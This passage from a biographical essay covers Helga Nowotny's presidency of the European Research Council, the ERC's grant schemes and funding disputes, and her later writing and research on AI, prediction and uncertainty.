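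Nowotny says most officials expected the council's 22 members, who were busy and unpaid, to tire and gradually withdraw. The workload was heavy. The council had to set up 25 panels covering all fields of scholarship, and the first call, in April 2007, brought in more than 9,000 applications. Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, the first secretary general, represented the council in Brussels. He recalled in the ERC's newsletter that fundamental differences with the Commission's administration had brought the ERC to the brink several times during his 30 months there.

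An independent panel that included the former British minister Sainsbury confirmed the problem. In *Towards a world class Frontier Research Organisation* (Vike-Freiberga, Sainsbury and colleagues, 2009), the panel found no political interference in the choice of projects and reported that several countries were already using the ERC's rankings to fund its runners-up. But it called the governance "a source of great frustration and ongoing low level conflict". Grant holders had to account for their work in time sheets, as if they were contractors, although frontier research often changes course. The personnel rules also kept experienced scientists out of management.

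The panel was satisfied with the science, and most of its complaints were about the administration, so Germany and the UK had been partly right to worry about the Commission.

Nowotny thought the report fair. She believes her background in STS helped her in these years, because she looked for the structural causes of obstacles while some of the natural scientists took them personally. Her own account is the only source for this, but her colleagues did choose her to lead them soon afterwards.

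The panel had wanted one senior scientist to replace both the secretary general and the director of the agency, which would have joined strategy and execution. The reform that took effect in 2014 instead merged the secretary general's post with the president's and made the new post full-time in Brussels, but the agency kept its own director and stayed attached to the Commission. König told Gallardo (2015), in *Hitting the ceiling*, that staff constraints still limited the ERC's ability to innovate.

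### President, 2010 to 2013

Kafatos announced in January 2010 that he would step down. He wrote that the ERC had taken far more of his time than he expected and that he wanted to return to his laboratory. As CORDIS's *Nowotny named as new ERC President* reports, the council elected Nowotny unanimously, and she took office on 1 March. She was 72.

She served until the end of 2013. In the 2022 interview she says she stayed until the Framework Programme ended "in December 2014", but that programme ended in 2013. The ERC's *Statement by European Research Council President Professor Helga Nowotny* (2013), issued that December, confirms that the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Bourguignon was to succeed her on 1 January 2014.

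During her presidency the ERC went from two main types of grant to five. Papazoglou (2012) presented the planned budgets for 2013, her last year:

| Grant | Intended for | Introduced | Budget for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Researchers 2 to 7 years after the doctorate | 2007 | €398 million |
| Consolidator | Researchers 7 to 12 years after the doctorate | 2013 | €523 million |
| Advanced | Established researchers | 2008 | €662 million |
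| Synergy | Small groups with complementary skills | 2011 | €150 million |
| Proof of Concept | Grant holders bringing a result closer to use | 2011 | €10 million |

The ERC created the Consolidator Grant in response to rising numbers of applications. It split the Starting Grant in two, so that people just out of their doctorates no longer competed with people who had ten years' experience. The Synergy Grant was more controversial, and critics asked whether the ERC was quietly going back to consortia, the large partnerships of institutions that other EU programmes require. Nowotny said in CORDIS's *ERC breathes life into 11 new projects* that the scheme let outstanding scientists explore questions they had formulated together, beyond what she called "normal" science. The grant comes closer to the teamwork of Mode 2 than anything else the ERC offered, though only scientists take part.

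The biggest political fight was over Horizon 2020, the Framework Programme for 2014 to 2020. In November 2011 the Commission proposed about €80 billion in total and a 77% increase for the ERC. Nowotny signed a joint statement by the ERC and a group of leading European industrialists, the ERT, that called €80 billion "the bare minimum". Scientists published an open letter in newspapers across Europe, and a petition against cuts collected more than 150,000 signatures. But in February 2013 the heads of government agreed on only about €69 billion, as Research Professional News' *Horizon 2020 could receive €69bn as scientists' pleas ignored* (2013) reported. Nowotny called the decision "disappointing". The final figure was €70.2 billion.

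The ERC did much better than the programme as a whole. Its budget rose from €7.5 billion to over €13 billion, and its share of the EU's research programme rose from 15% to 17%. The budget increase is roughly three-quarters before inflation. Science in the net's *Jean-Pierre Bourguignon appointed next President of ERC* puts it at nearly 60%, presumably after allowing for inflation. Nowotny described the result as a vote of confidence. It is hard to say how much of it she achieved, because the commissioner at the time, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, was already calling herself the ERC's greatest fan. Grants were still hard to get despite the extra money. Horizon 2020 Projects' *ERC achievement report released* counts 9,410 proposals for the three main grants in 2013, about a third more than the year before, and the ERC awarded around 900 grants.

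### Looking for bias in the panels

If excellence is the only criterion, fair selection depends on panels recognising it equally well in everyone. The ERC set up a working group to check whether panels treated women and men equally, particularly in the last stage of evaluation, when applicants for some grants are interviewed.

Nowotny told Esposito that it found very few women in physics, but that those who reached the last stage were usually very good and did well. In the social sciences, she said, almost as many women as men reached that stage, and the results were by and large fair there too. Women fell behind at the last stage only in the life sciences, and this happened year after year.

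Nowotny guesses that the cause lies in how laboratories and clinics work. In medicine especially, a director often decides who studies which problem, so young researchers get less chance to develop their own ideas, and she thinks women are less able to resist. The panel then notices a lack of independence in the interview. She admits that the data were too limited to confirm this. The panels may also have been less ready to see independence in women, and the success figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even if Nowotny is right, a panel that applies the rules fairly would still put women at a disadvantage because of unfair treatment in the laboratory.

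The ERC also tried to observe bias directly. Agency staff who sat in on panel meetings wrote down any remark, however casual, that might point to unconscious bias, and reported the remarks to the panel without naming the speakers. Most members were taken aback. Nowotny does not know how long the effect lasted.

### Countries that win few grants

The distribution of grants between countries caused a much more public dispute. By March 2012 the ERC had awarded about 2,500 grants, half of them to Germany, France and the UK. The countries that had joined the EU most recently hosted just over 50. About 90 grant holders came from those countries, and nearly half of them worked elsewhere.

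Some members of the European Parliament wanted ERC grants spread more evenly across countries, but Nowotny refused. She told the news service Science|Business, in *ERC stands firm on excellence* (2012), that the ERC would not abolish its principle of excellence and that the countries had to change. She argued that a country spending less than 0.9% of its GDP on research and development lacked the infrastructure and prospects to keep its young people. She said a researcher in Bucharest practically needed a second job to live on, and so had little time to build up the track record that ERC panels expect. She also thought some national systems did not evaluate research impartially. She recommended using the EU's regional development money for laboratories and pointed to Poland, which had set up a funding agency modelled on the ERC.

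Her diagnosis is convincing, but it also shows a difficulty with the principle. If a talented researcher in Bucharest has a thin record because of a second job, a panel that judges records will partly measure salaries. Merton, her teacher at Columbia, had described how scientists who are already recognized tend to receive more recognition. Still, quotas would have brought back *juste retour*, and the ERC would probably have lost the reputation that made its grants worth winning.

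The gap has not closed. In its 2026 white paper, *Widening excellence*, the ERC's Scientific Council repeats much of what Nowotny said in 2012: national policy and investment matter most, and excellence must remain the sole criterion. Times Higher Education's *'Persistent imbalance' in ERC grants 'undermines science'* lists the weaker networks and poorer application support that the council identified, and notes some improvement over the past decade. More than 15 countries now run schemes to support applicants, and some fund good proposals that the ERC could not afford.

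The white paper comes from the ERC, so it can be expected to defend the rules. But Leszek Kaczmarek, who chairs the council's working group on the subject, goes further than Nowotny did. He warned in Ad Valvas, a Dutch university paper, of a possible "postcode bias", in which reviewers unconsciously mark down applicants because of where they come from, and compared it to the bias against women. He also told Delta, another university paper, that many researchers in these countries do not apply because they think they have no chance.

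### How others judge the ERC

Most outside judgements are very favourable. Schögler calls the ERC probably the most impressive piece of institution building for science within the EU. The neuroscientist Bart De Strooper, in Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*, calls it "the best thing that Europe has ever done for research". König is more reserved, perhaps because he worked there. In Europe of Knowledge's *Ten years of the European Research Council*, he said that before he arrived he had known the ERC only as a body that constantly advertised its success, and that he then found a great amount of tension there.

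The ERC's independence is still not secure. In *FP10*, Højgaard (2025) discusses a Commission plan to combine EU research programmes with other funds in a European Competitiveness Fund. Critics fear that political criteria could replace merit as the basis for decisions.

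## Advisory work, honours and the turn to AI since 2014

Nowotny was 76 when her term at the ERC ended, and she kept working. She told CUHK in January 2025 that academics never really retire, but go on giving advice, sitting on committees and writing, without the teaching. She has done most of her writing on AI in her eighties.

### Committees and honours

| Body | What it does | Nowotny's role | In late 2026 |
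|---|---|---|---|
| ERA Council Forum Austria | Advised the Austrian science ministry on European research policy | Chair | Ended, apparently after a last conference in November 2019 |
| Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings | Bring Nobel laureates and young scientists together every summer on Lake Constance | Vice-president, still in March 2024 | No longer on her CV |
| Nanyang Technological University | University in Singapore | Visiting professor, until 2022 at the latest | Ended |
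| Search committee for an ERC president | Looked for candidates to lead the ERC | Member, 2020 | Ended |
| Austrian Council for Sciences, Technology and Innovation | Advises the government on research policy | Member, and a member of its predecessor in 2022 | Still a member |
| Complexity Science Hub | Vienna institute that uses mathematics and data to study systems with many interacting parts | Chair of the scientific advisory board | Still chair |

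The last column follows Nowotny's undated short CV, which lists her current posts. The CV omits the Lindau vice-presidency, although the Paris Institute for Advanced Study still gave her that title in 2024. She has kept in touch with the meetings, and her list of *Invited Lectures* for 2026 includes a talk in Lindau on 29 June about the use of AI in science.

The ERC needed a new president after Mauro Ferrari, who had started in January 2020, resigned that April. Maria Leptin, a German developmental biologist, eventually took the post.

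Nowotny has about a dozen honorary doctorates, including a Doctor of Letters from Oxford, according to the longer CV from the Complexity Science Hub. She received the Bernal Prize, a lifetime award from the international society of STS scholars, for her research. In 2017 the British Academy gave her its President's Medal for service to the humanities and social sciences, probably as much for her work as an organiser as for her research.

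On 28 April 2026, Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona gave honorary doctorates to Nowotny and Leptin. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *UPF Honors Two Architects of the European Research Council* (2026), Nowotny called the ERC "a miracle", a moment when scientists had spoken with one voice. She also said science is "incomplete" without the social sciences and humanities, much as she had argued when the ERC divided its first budget.

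### Uncertainty and digital time

In *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (2015), Nowotny argues for embracing uncertainty instead of fearing it. The Financial Times put the book on its list of the year's best. Researchers embrace uncertainty as part of their work, since nobody doing fundamental research knows where it will lead. She thinks other people find this harder, partly because evolution has not equipped us to deal well with probabilities. In her conversation with Esposito, she gave the example of doctors who cannot explain what a probability means and whose patients leave the consultation shattered as a result.

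Her advice still allows for forecasts. In Hong Kong ten years later, she said that the world is full of probabilities and that people can act on them. But the advice is easier to follow for a scientist with a secure post than for someone who doesn't know how long their job will last.

Digital technology brought Nowotny back to an earlier subject, time. In a lecture in Uppsala in February 2020, she set out what she called "digital time", a new kind of time alongside physical, biological and social time. In *Between the mud and the sky*, which opens the first chapter of her 2021 book on AI, she dates the beginning of digital time to the mid-1940s, when a small group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was building an electronic computer that put Alan Turing's ideas into practice.

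Digital time changes who is present, since someone on another continent can be closer, in practice, than the person in the next room. It also strengthens the "extended present" that Nowotny had described in *Eigenzeit*, because a computer model lets people see and react to events that have not yet happened. She told Esposito that she had anticipated something like this without knowing how it would turn out.

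### How the book on AI came about

In the introduction to *In AI We Trust* (2021), Nowotny describes several false starts before she found her subject. Her work on time and uncertainty had left her with two questions: how digital devices change people's experience of time, and how far powerful computers can help people cope with what they do not know. Both led her to prediction, because predictions about the future change what people do now.

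She had also attended many meetings about AI, including those of the World Economic Forum, and found that the participants recognised plenty of uncertainties but offered few solutions. Singapore impressed her more. It seemed to her a small country that felt vulnerable and was determined to prepare for the future, and she had come across more debates, workshops and reports on the subject there than anywhere else.

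At one conference, the organisers had an AI sort participants into groups and write a haiku for each. Nowotny did not like her group's, so she wrote her first haiku on the flight home. She used its last line, "future needs wisdom", as a chapter title in *In AI We Trust* and later as the title of her memoir.

She wrote most of the book before the COVID-19 pandemic and finished it in January 2021, after several lockdowns that she found productive.

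### The prediction paradox

The book's paradox is that people use AI to gain more control over the future, but lose some of that control because AI can also make them act as it predicts. Nowotny is thinking of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, which she believes algorithms can now bring about among very large numbers of people at once.

In an overview of the book, *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny mentions unemployment offices among the institutions that use algorithms to identify who is likely to benefit from their services. She does not develop the example, but it illustrates the mechanism well.

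Suppose a job centre uses a program trained on past records, which gives a 55-year-old woman a 20% chance of finding work within six months. The centre has few training places and gives them to people with better odds. Without a course, she finds no work. The centre adds her case to its records, and the next woman like her gets an even lower figure. A course might have raised her chance to 50%, but the centre never finds out because it followed the program's prediction.

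The centre has gained some control, since it can plan its spending, and the woman has lost some. Nowotny usually writes that "we" use AI to gain control and that it then reduces "our" agency, which obscures how the gain and the loss can fall to different people. The woman's beliefs also make no difference in this case, and she may never hear of the forecast.

Nowotny puts more weight on belief. In her recurring example, which she also used in her essay *In AI We Trust* (2021) for The Montréal Review, an algorithm tells a person their risk of getting a certain disease. The person forgets that the figure is only a probability, starts to believe that the illness will come, and adapts to it in advance.

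This is a rather weak example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Expecting a disease does not usually cause it, and health warnings are meant to prevent what they predict, as when a smoker quits and becomes less likely to fall ill. The example works better when applied to the person's life, because someone who expects to be ill at fifty may not start a degree or a business at forty, whether or not they ever become ill.

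People also ignore many predictions. Nowotny points out that epidemiologists had long warned of a pandemic but governments were still unprepared, while the same societies followed algorithms' advice on what to buy. So the paradox depends on which predictions people believe. She suggests that we trust a predictive algorithm because it addresses us personally, and distrust "the system" behind it because it seems impersonal. This is plausible and testable, but she offers it only as a guess.

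### A return to determinism

Nowotny's larger fear is that people will go back to thinking of the future as fixed. For most of history, she says, they believed that gods or destiny had already decided what would happen to them. They came to see the future as open and partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries. She takes this idea from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck and counts it among humanity's greatest social inventions. An algorithm learns from data about the past, so if people do what it predicts, their future will look more like their past.

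Esposito has compared predictive algorithms with divination, and Nowotny likes the comparison. Both are supposed to predict what will happen to a particular person, whereas ordinary statistics describe groups. Nowotny insists that you can never learn anything about an individual from a probability. That is too strong, since a patient with a 40% risk has better reason to see a doctor than one with a 1% risk, but she is right that neither patient knows what will happen.

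Nowotny fears a change in both behaviour and belief. The change in behaviour is easier to check, for instance by comparing what people choose with and without an algorithm's recommendations. It is much harder to tell whether people who follow a recommendation have stopped believing in an open future. Most of them probably follow it just because it is convenient, and Nowotny says that people trade their data for convenience.

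### One reviewer's objections

Noreen Herzfeld, who works at a Catholic school of theology in Minnesota, reviewed *In AI We Trust* and found it engaging and wide-ranging but vague about remedies. Nowotny wants AI developers to embrace ambiguity and draw on the humanities and our cultural heritage. Herzfeld asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and still be useful, and whose heritage it should draw on. She agrees with Nowotny that ethics is more than a checklist, but complains that the book offers little alternative. Because the book starts with the Anthropocene, the idea of an epoch shaped by human beings, she also expected it to discuss how much energy and water AI uses, but found nothing about it.

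The complaint about energy and water is hard to answer, because Nowotny writes in her introduction that people rarely think about digitalisation and the environmental crisis together, and so set herself the task of doing so. She has since partly addressed it by mentioning data centres' energy and water demands in her later essays.

The complaint about remedies is also mostly fair. Nowotny is strongest in this book when she describes how predictions affect people, and a ministry cannot introduce "wisdom" as a policy. Two years later she did make concrete proposals, though they concerned research and education more than the design of AI systems.

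### After ChatGPT

Nowotny's book, about algorithms that predict what people will do, came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Generative AI, which produces text and images, raised a different problem for her, because people talk to it. In *The Illusion of Control*, a talk to Academia Europaea in Munich in October 2023, she said that developers had built systems like GPT-4 to make us believe we are communicating with a human. She contrasted this with the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico's claim that we understand only what we make. She wrote that year that even leading experts admit they do not fully understand how large language models work.

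She developed her views at greater length in *AI as an Agent of Change* (2023), a report for the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium. Its title comes from Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of the printing press, and Nowotny uses the comparison to trace how people have handed tasks involving knowledge over to technology. Writing let people store knowledge outside their memories, though Plato deplored its effect on memory. Printing let them spread knowledge to strangers across Europe. She argues that with generative AI, people have for the first time handed over the production of new knowledge.

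She made three recommendations with the academy:

1. Launch a public campaign, "AI for citizens – citizens for AI", to help people understand AI and use it for their own benefit.
2. Make basic research on AI a high priority and fund it the way the ERC does.
3. Support research on AI's effects on society in areas that large companies are unlikely to study.

The second recommendation addresses the low public share of investment in AI research and development, which she puts at a tenth in the US and the EU. An ERC-style programme would make researchers more independent, but it would not by itself pay for the computing power she says they lack, which costs far more than a typical grant.

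### Existential risk

Nowotny has dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In the Flemish report she called the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models an "irresponsible use of hype". A year later, during a month-long writing residency in Paris on "AI and the illusion of control", she described existential risk as something people conjure up to divert attention from present problems. In *Bringing back friction* (2025), she noted that companies issue such warnings while continuing to build AI, and concluded that the warnings are "a willful distraction".

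This argument isn't very good. If a company keeps building what it calls dangerous, that is a reason to doubt its sincerity, but little evidence about the danger itself. The open letter came from a nonprofit organisation, many of its signatories worked at universities, and a pause would hardly have helped the laboratories sell their products. In 2023 Nowotny also placed these risks in a "faraway and hypothetical" future. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so this view is harder to defend now.

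Her views are also closer to those of the people she criticises than her tone suggests. She went to Paris asking whether humans are still in control of AI, and in particular whether armed forces are delegating too much to autonomous weapons. She seems to disagree with the people she criticises mainly about how and how soon control would be lost. She favours the view that people and governments hand it over bit by bit, largely to a few big companies.

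### Friction

*Bringing back friction* is about what happens when AI combines knowledge from many disciplines. Nowotny's main example is AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has in principle revealed the shapes of about 200 million proteins, whereas a doctoral student might once have spent a whole thesis on one. She lists the conditions that made this possible: a well-defined problem, a team from several disciplines, ample computing power, and a public database that thousands of scientists had filled over many years.

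She thinks success of this kind tempts people to treat society the same way. Everyone in a laboratory can agree on what the problem is, but people outside it often disagree about whether there is a problem at all and have to negotiate. A system that settles their differences quickly may keep them from working out what they want. She calls this resistance "friction" and points out that nothing can move without some of it. Her most practical example is the right to appeal to a human being against an automated decision, which is worth much less once the appeals are automated too.

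AlphaFold2 does not quite fit the argument. Its interdisciplinary team consisted of people, who presumably had some friction among themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether AI can combine disciplines by itself. Nowotny also does not say how much friction is enough, though she grants that too much can bring havoc. But she is right on her central point, that a fast answer to a question people have not agreed on can make things worse.

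### The memoir, and AI in the laboratory

The Chinese University of Hong Kong Press published *Future Needs Wisdom* in 2024, and Nowotny launched it in Hong Kong in January 2025. She calls it an "intellectual memoir" and told the audience that it contains little about her childhood or her cousins. The book follows the questions that occupied her and the obstacles she met as a woman in universities and bureaucracies, and includes recent essays in which she revises her earlier ideas. Towards the end she writes that wisdom "means learning to live with ambivalence and to embrace uncertainty".

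She was fairly optimistic about AI at the launch. If we are wise, she said, we will use it "to empower human skills, not just to replace humans", for example to design experiments and search the literature, as long as somebody carefully checks the results. By October, in the essay on friction, she was less hopeful that this would happen. She cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks the big technology companies systematically undervalue human talent, and wrote that a change in their business model was "nowhere in sight".

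That autumn she also gave a public lecture in Vienna for the Austrian Academy of Sciences and IIASA, the institute that had helped run the project behind her first nuclear study. She discussed the search for eternal life, from the hero of the Epic of Gilgamesh to Silicon Valley executives, and the shift from a future that belonged to the gods to one that people entrust to algorithms. The lecture had the same title as the German edition of her memoir, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit*. IIASA dates that edition to 2025, and Nowotny presented it in Berlin and Vienna in January 2026.

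*Science Integrity in the Age of AI* contains Nowotny's most specific warning of 2026, which concerns the training of scientists. It sums up a discussion at a symposium of the NOMIS Foundation, a Swiss funder of research. The participants worried about "false expertise", when AI lets people do things they do not understand and cannot answer for. They also worried about graduate students, who used to learn the norms of good research by doing tasks that AI is now taking over. They thought that universities had so far reacted helplessly, and that the humanities were particularly unprepared.

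These are the group's views as she recorded them, so she may not share all of them. They go further than her essay of the previous year, in which she wrote that AI would not replace human researchers in the foreseeable future. Even if AI does not replace today's professors, a laboratory that no longer needs beginners will eventually run out of experienced people.

### Two research projects

At 89, Nowotny still leads a research project, the Socioscope, with Saadi Lahlou, a social psychologist who directs the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *The Socioscope*, the project runs from 2022 to 2028 and studies how local initiatives can change a whole system. The researchers collect detailed data on local attempts on several continents to produce, transport and eat food more sustainably. They use food as biologists use fruit flies, as a convenient case for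 learning about others.

Nowotny described the difficulty in the Flemish report. Case studies of social change are usually too small and too different from one another to compare, while large computer simulations leave out what people think they are doing. The Complexity Science Hub's *The Socioscope* explains that the Socioscope team wants to join the two by combining participants' own explanations with figures that can go into a model. AI now helps analyse the interviews and other texts, a task that would take people far longer. Nowotny and Lahlou presented this part of the work in Paris in January 2026.

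The other project began in 2026 and is about AI itself. Nowotny leads it with Stefan Thurner of the Complexity Science Hub, in collaboration with Vittorio Loreto and Luc Steels of Sony's computer science laboratories. She had thanked Thurner and Loreto in *In AI We Trust*. The NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* (2026) describes a worry that the field is becoming a "scientific monoculture", in which nearly everyone works on large language models and the technology behind them while other approaches die out. Nowotny had complained in 2023 that AI researchers often closed promising lines of work too early.

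The team is collecting publications, citations, patents and funding records from 75 years of AI research. It will use language models to measure how similar the ideas in them are, and draw family trees that show how subfields split and merged. This should let the researchers quantify the variety of approaches in each period and check whether it has shrunk.

A smaller number would not show that the field has made a mistake, because researchers also converge on a method when it works better than the others. The records are also incomplete, because much of the most advanced work now happens in companies, which, as Nowotny has pointed out, can keep their best algorithms secret. A map made from published documents could therefore miss some of the variety or sameness where it matters most.
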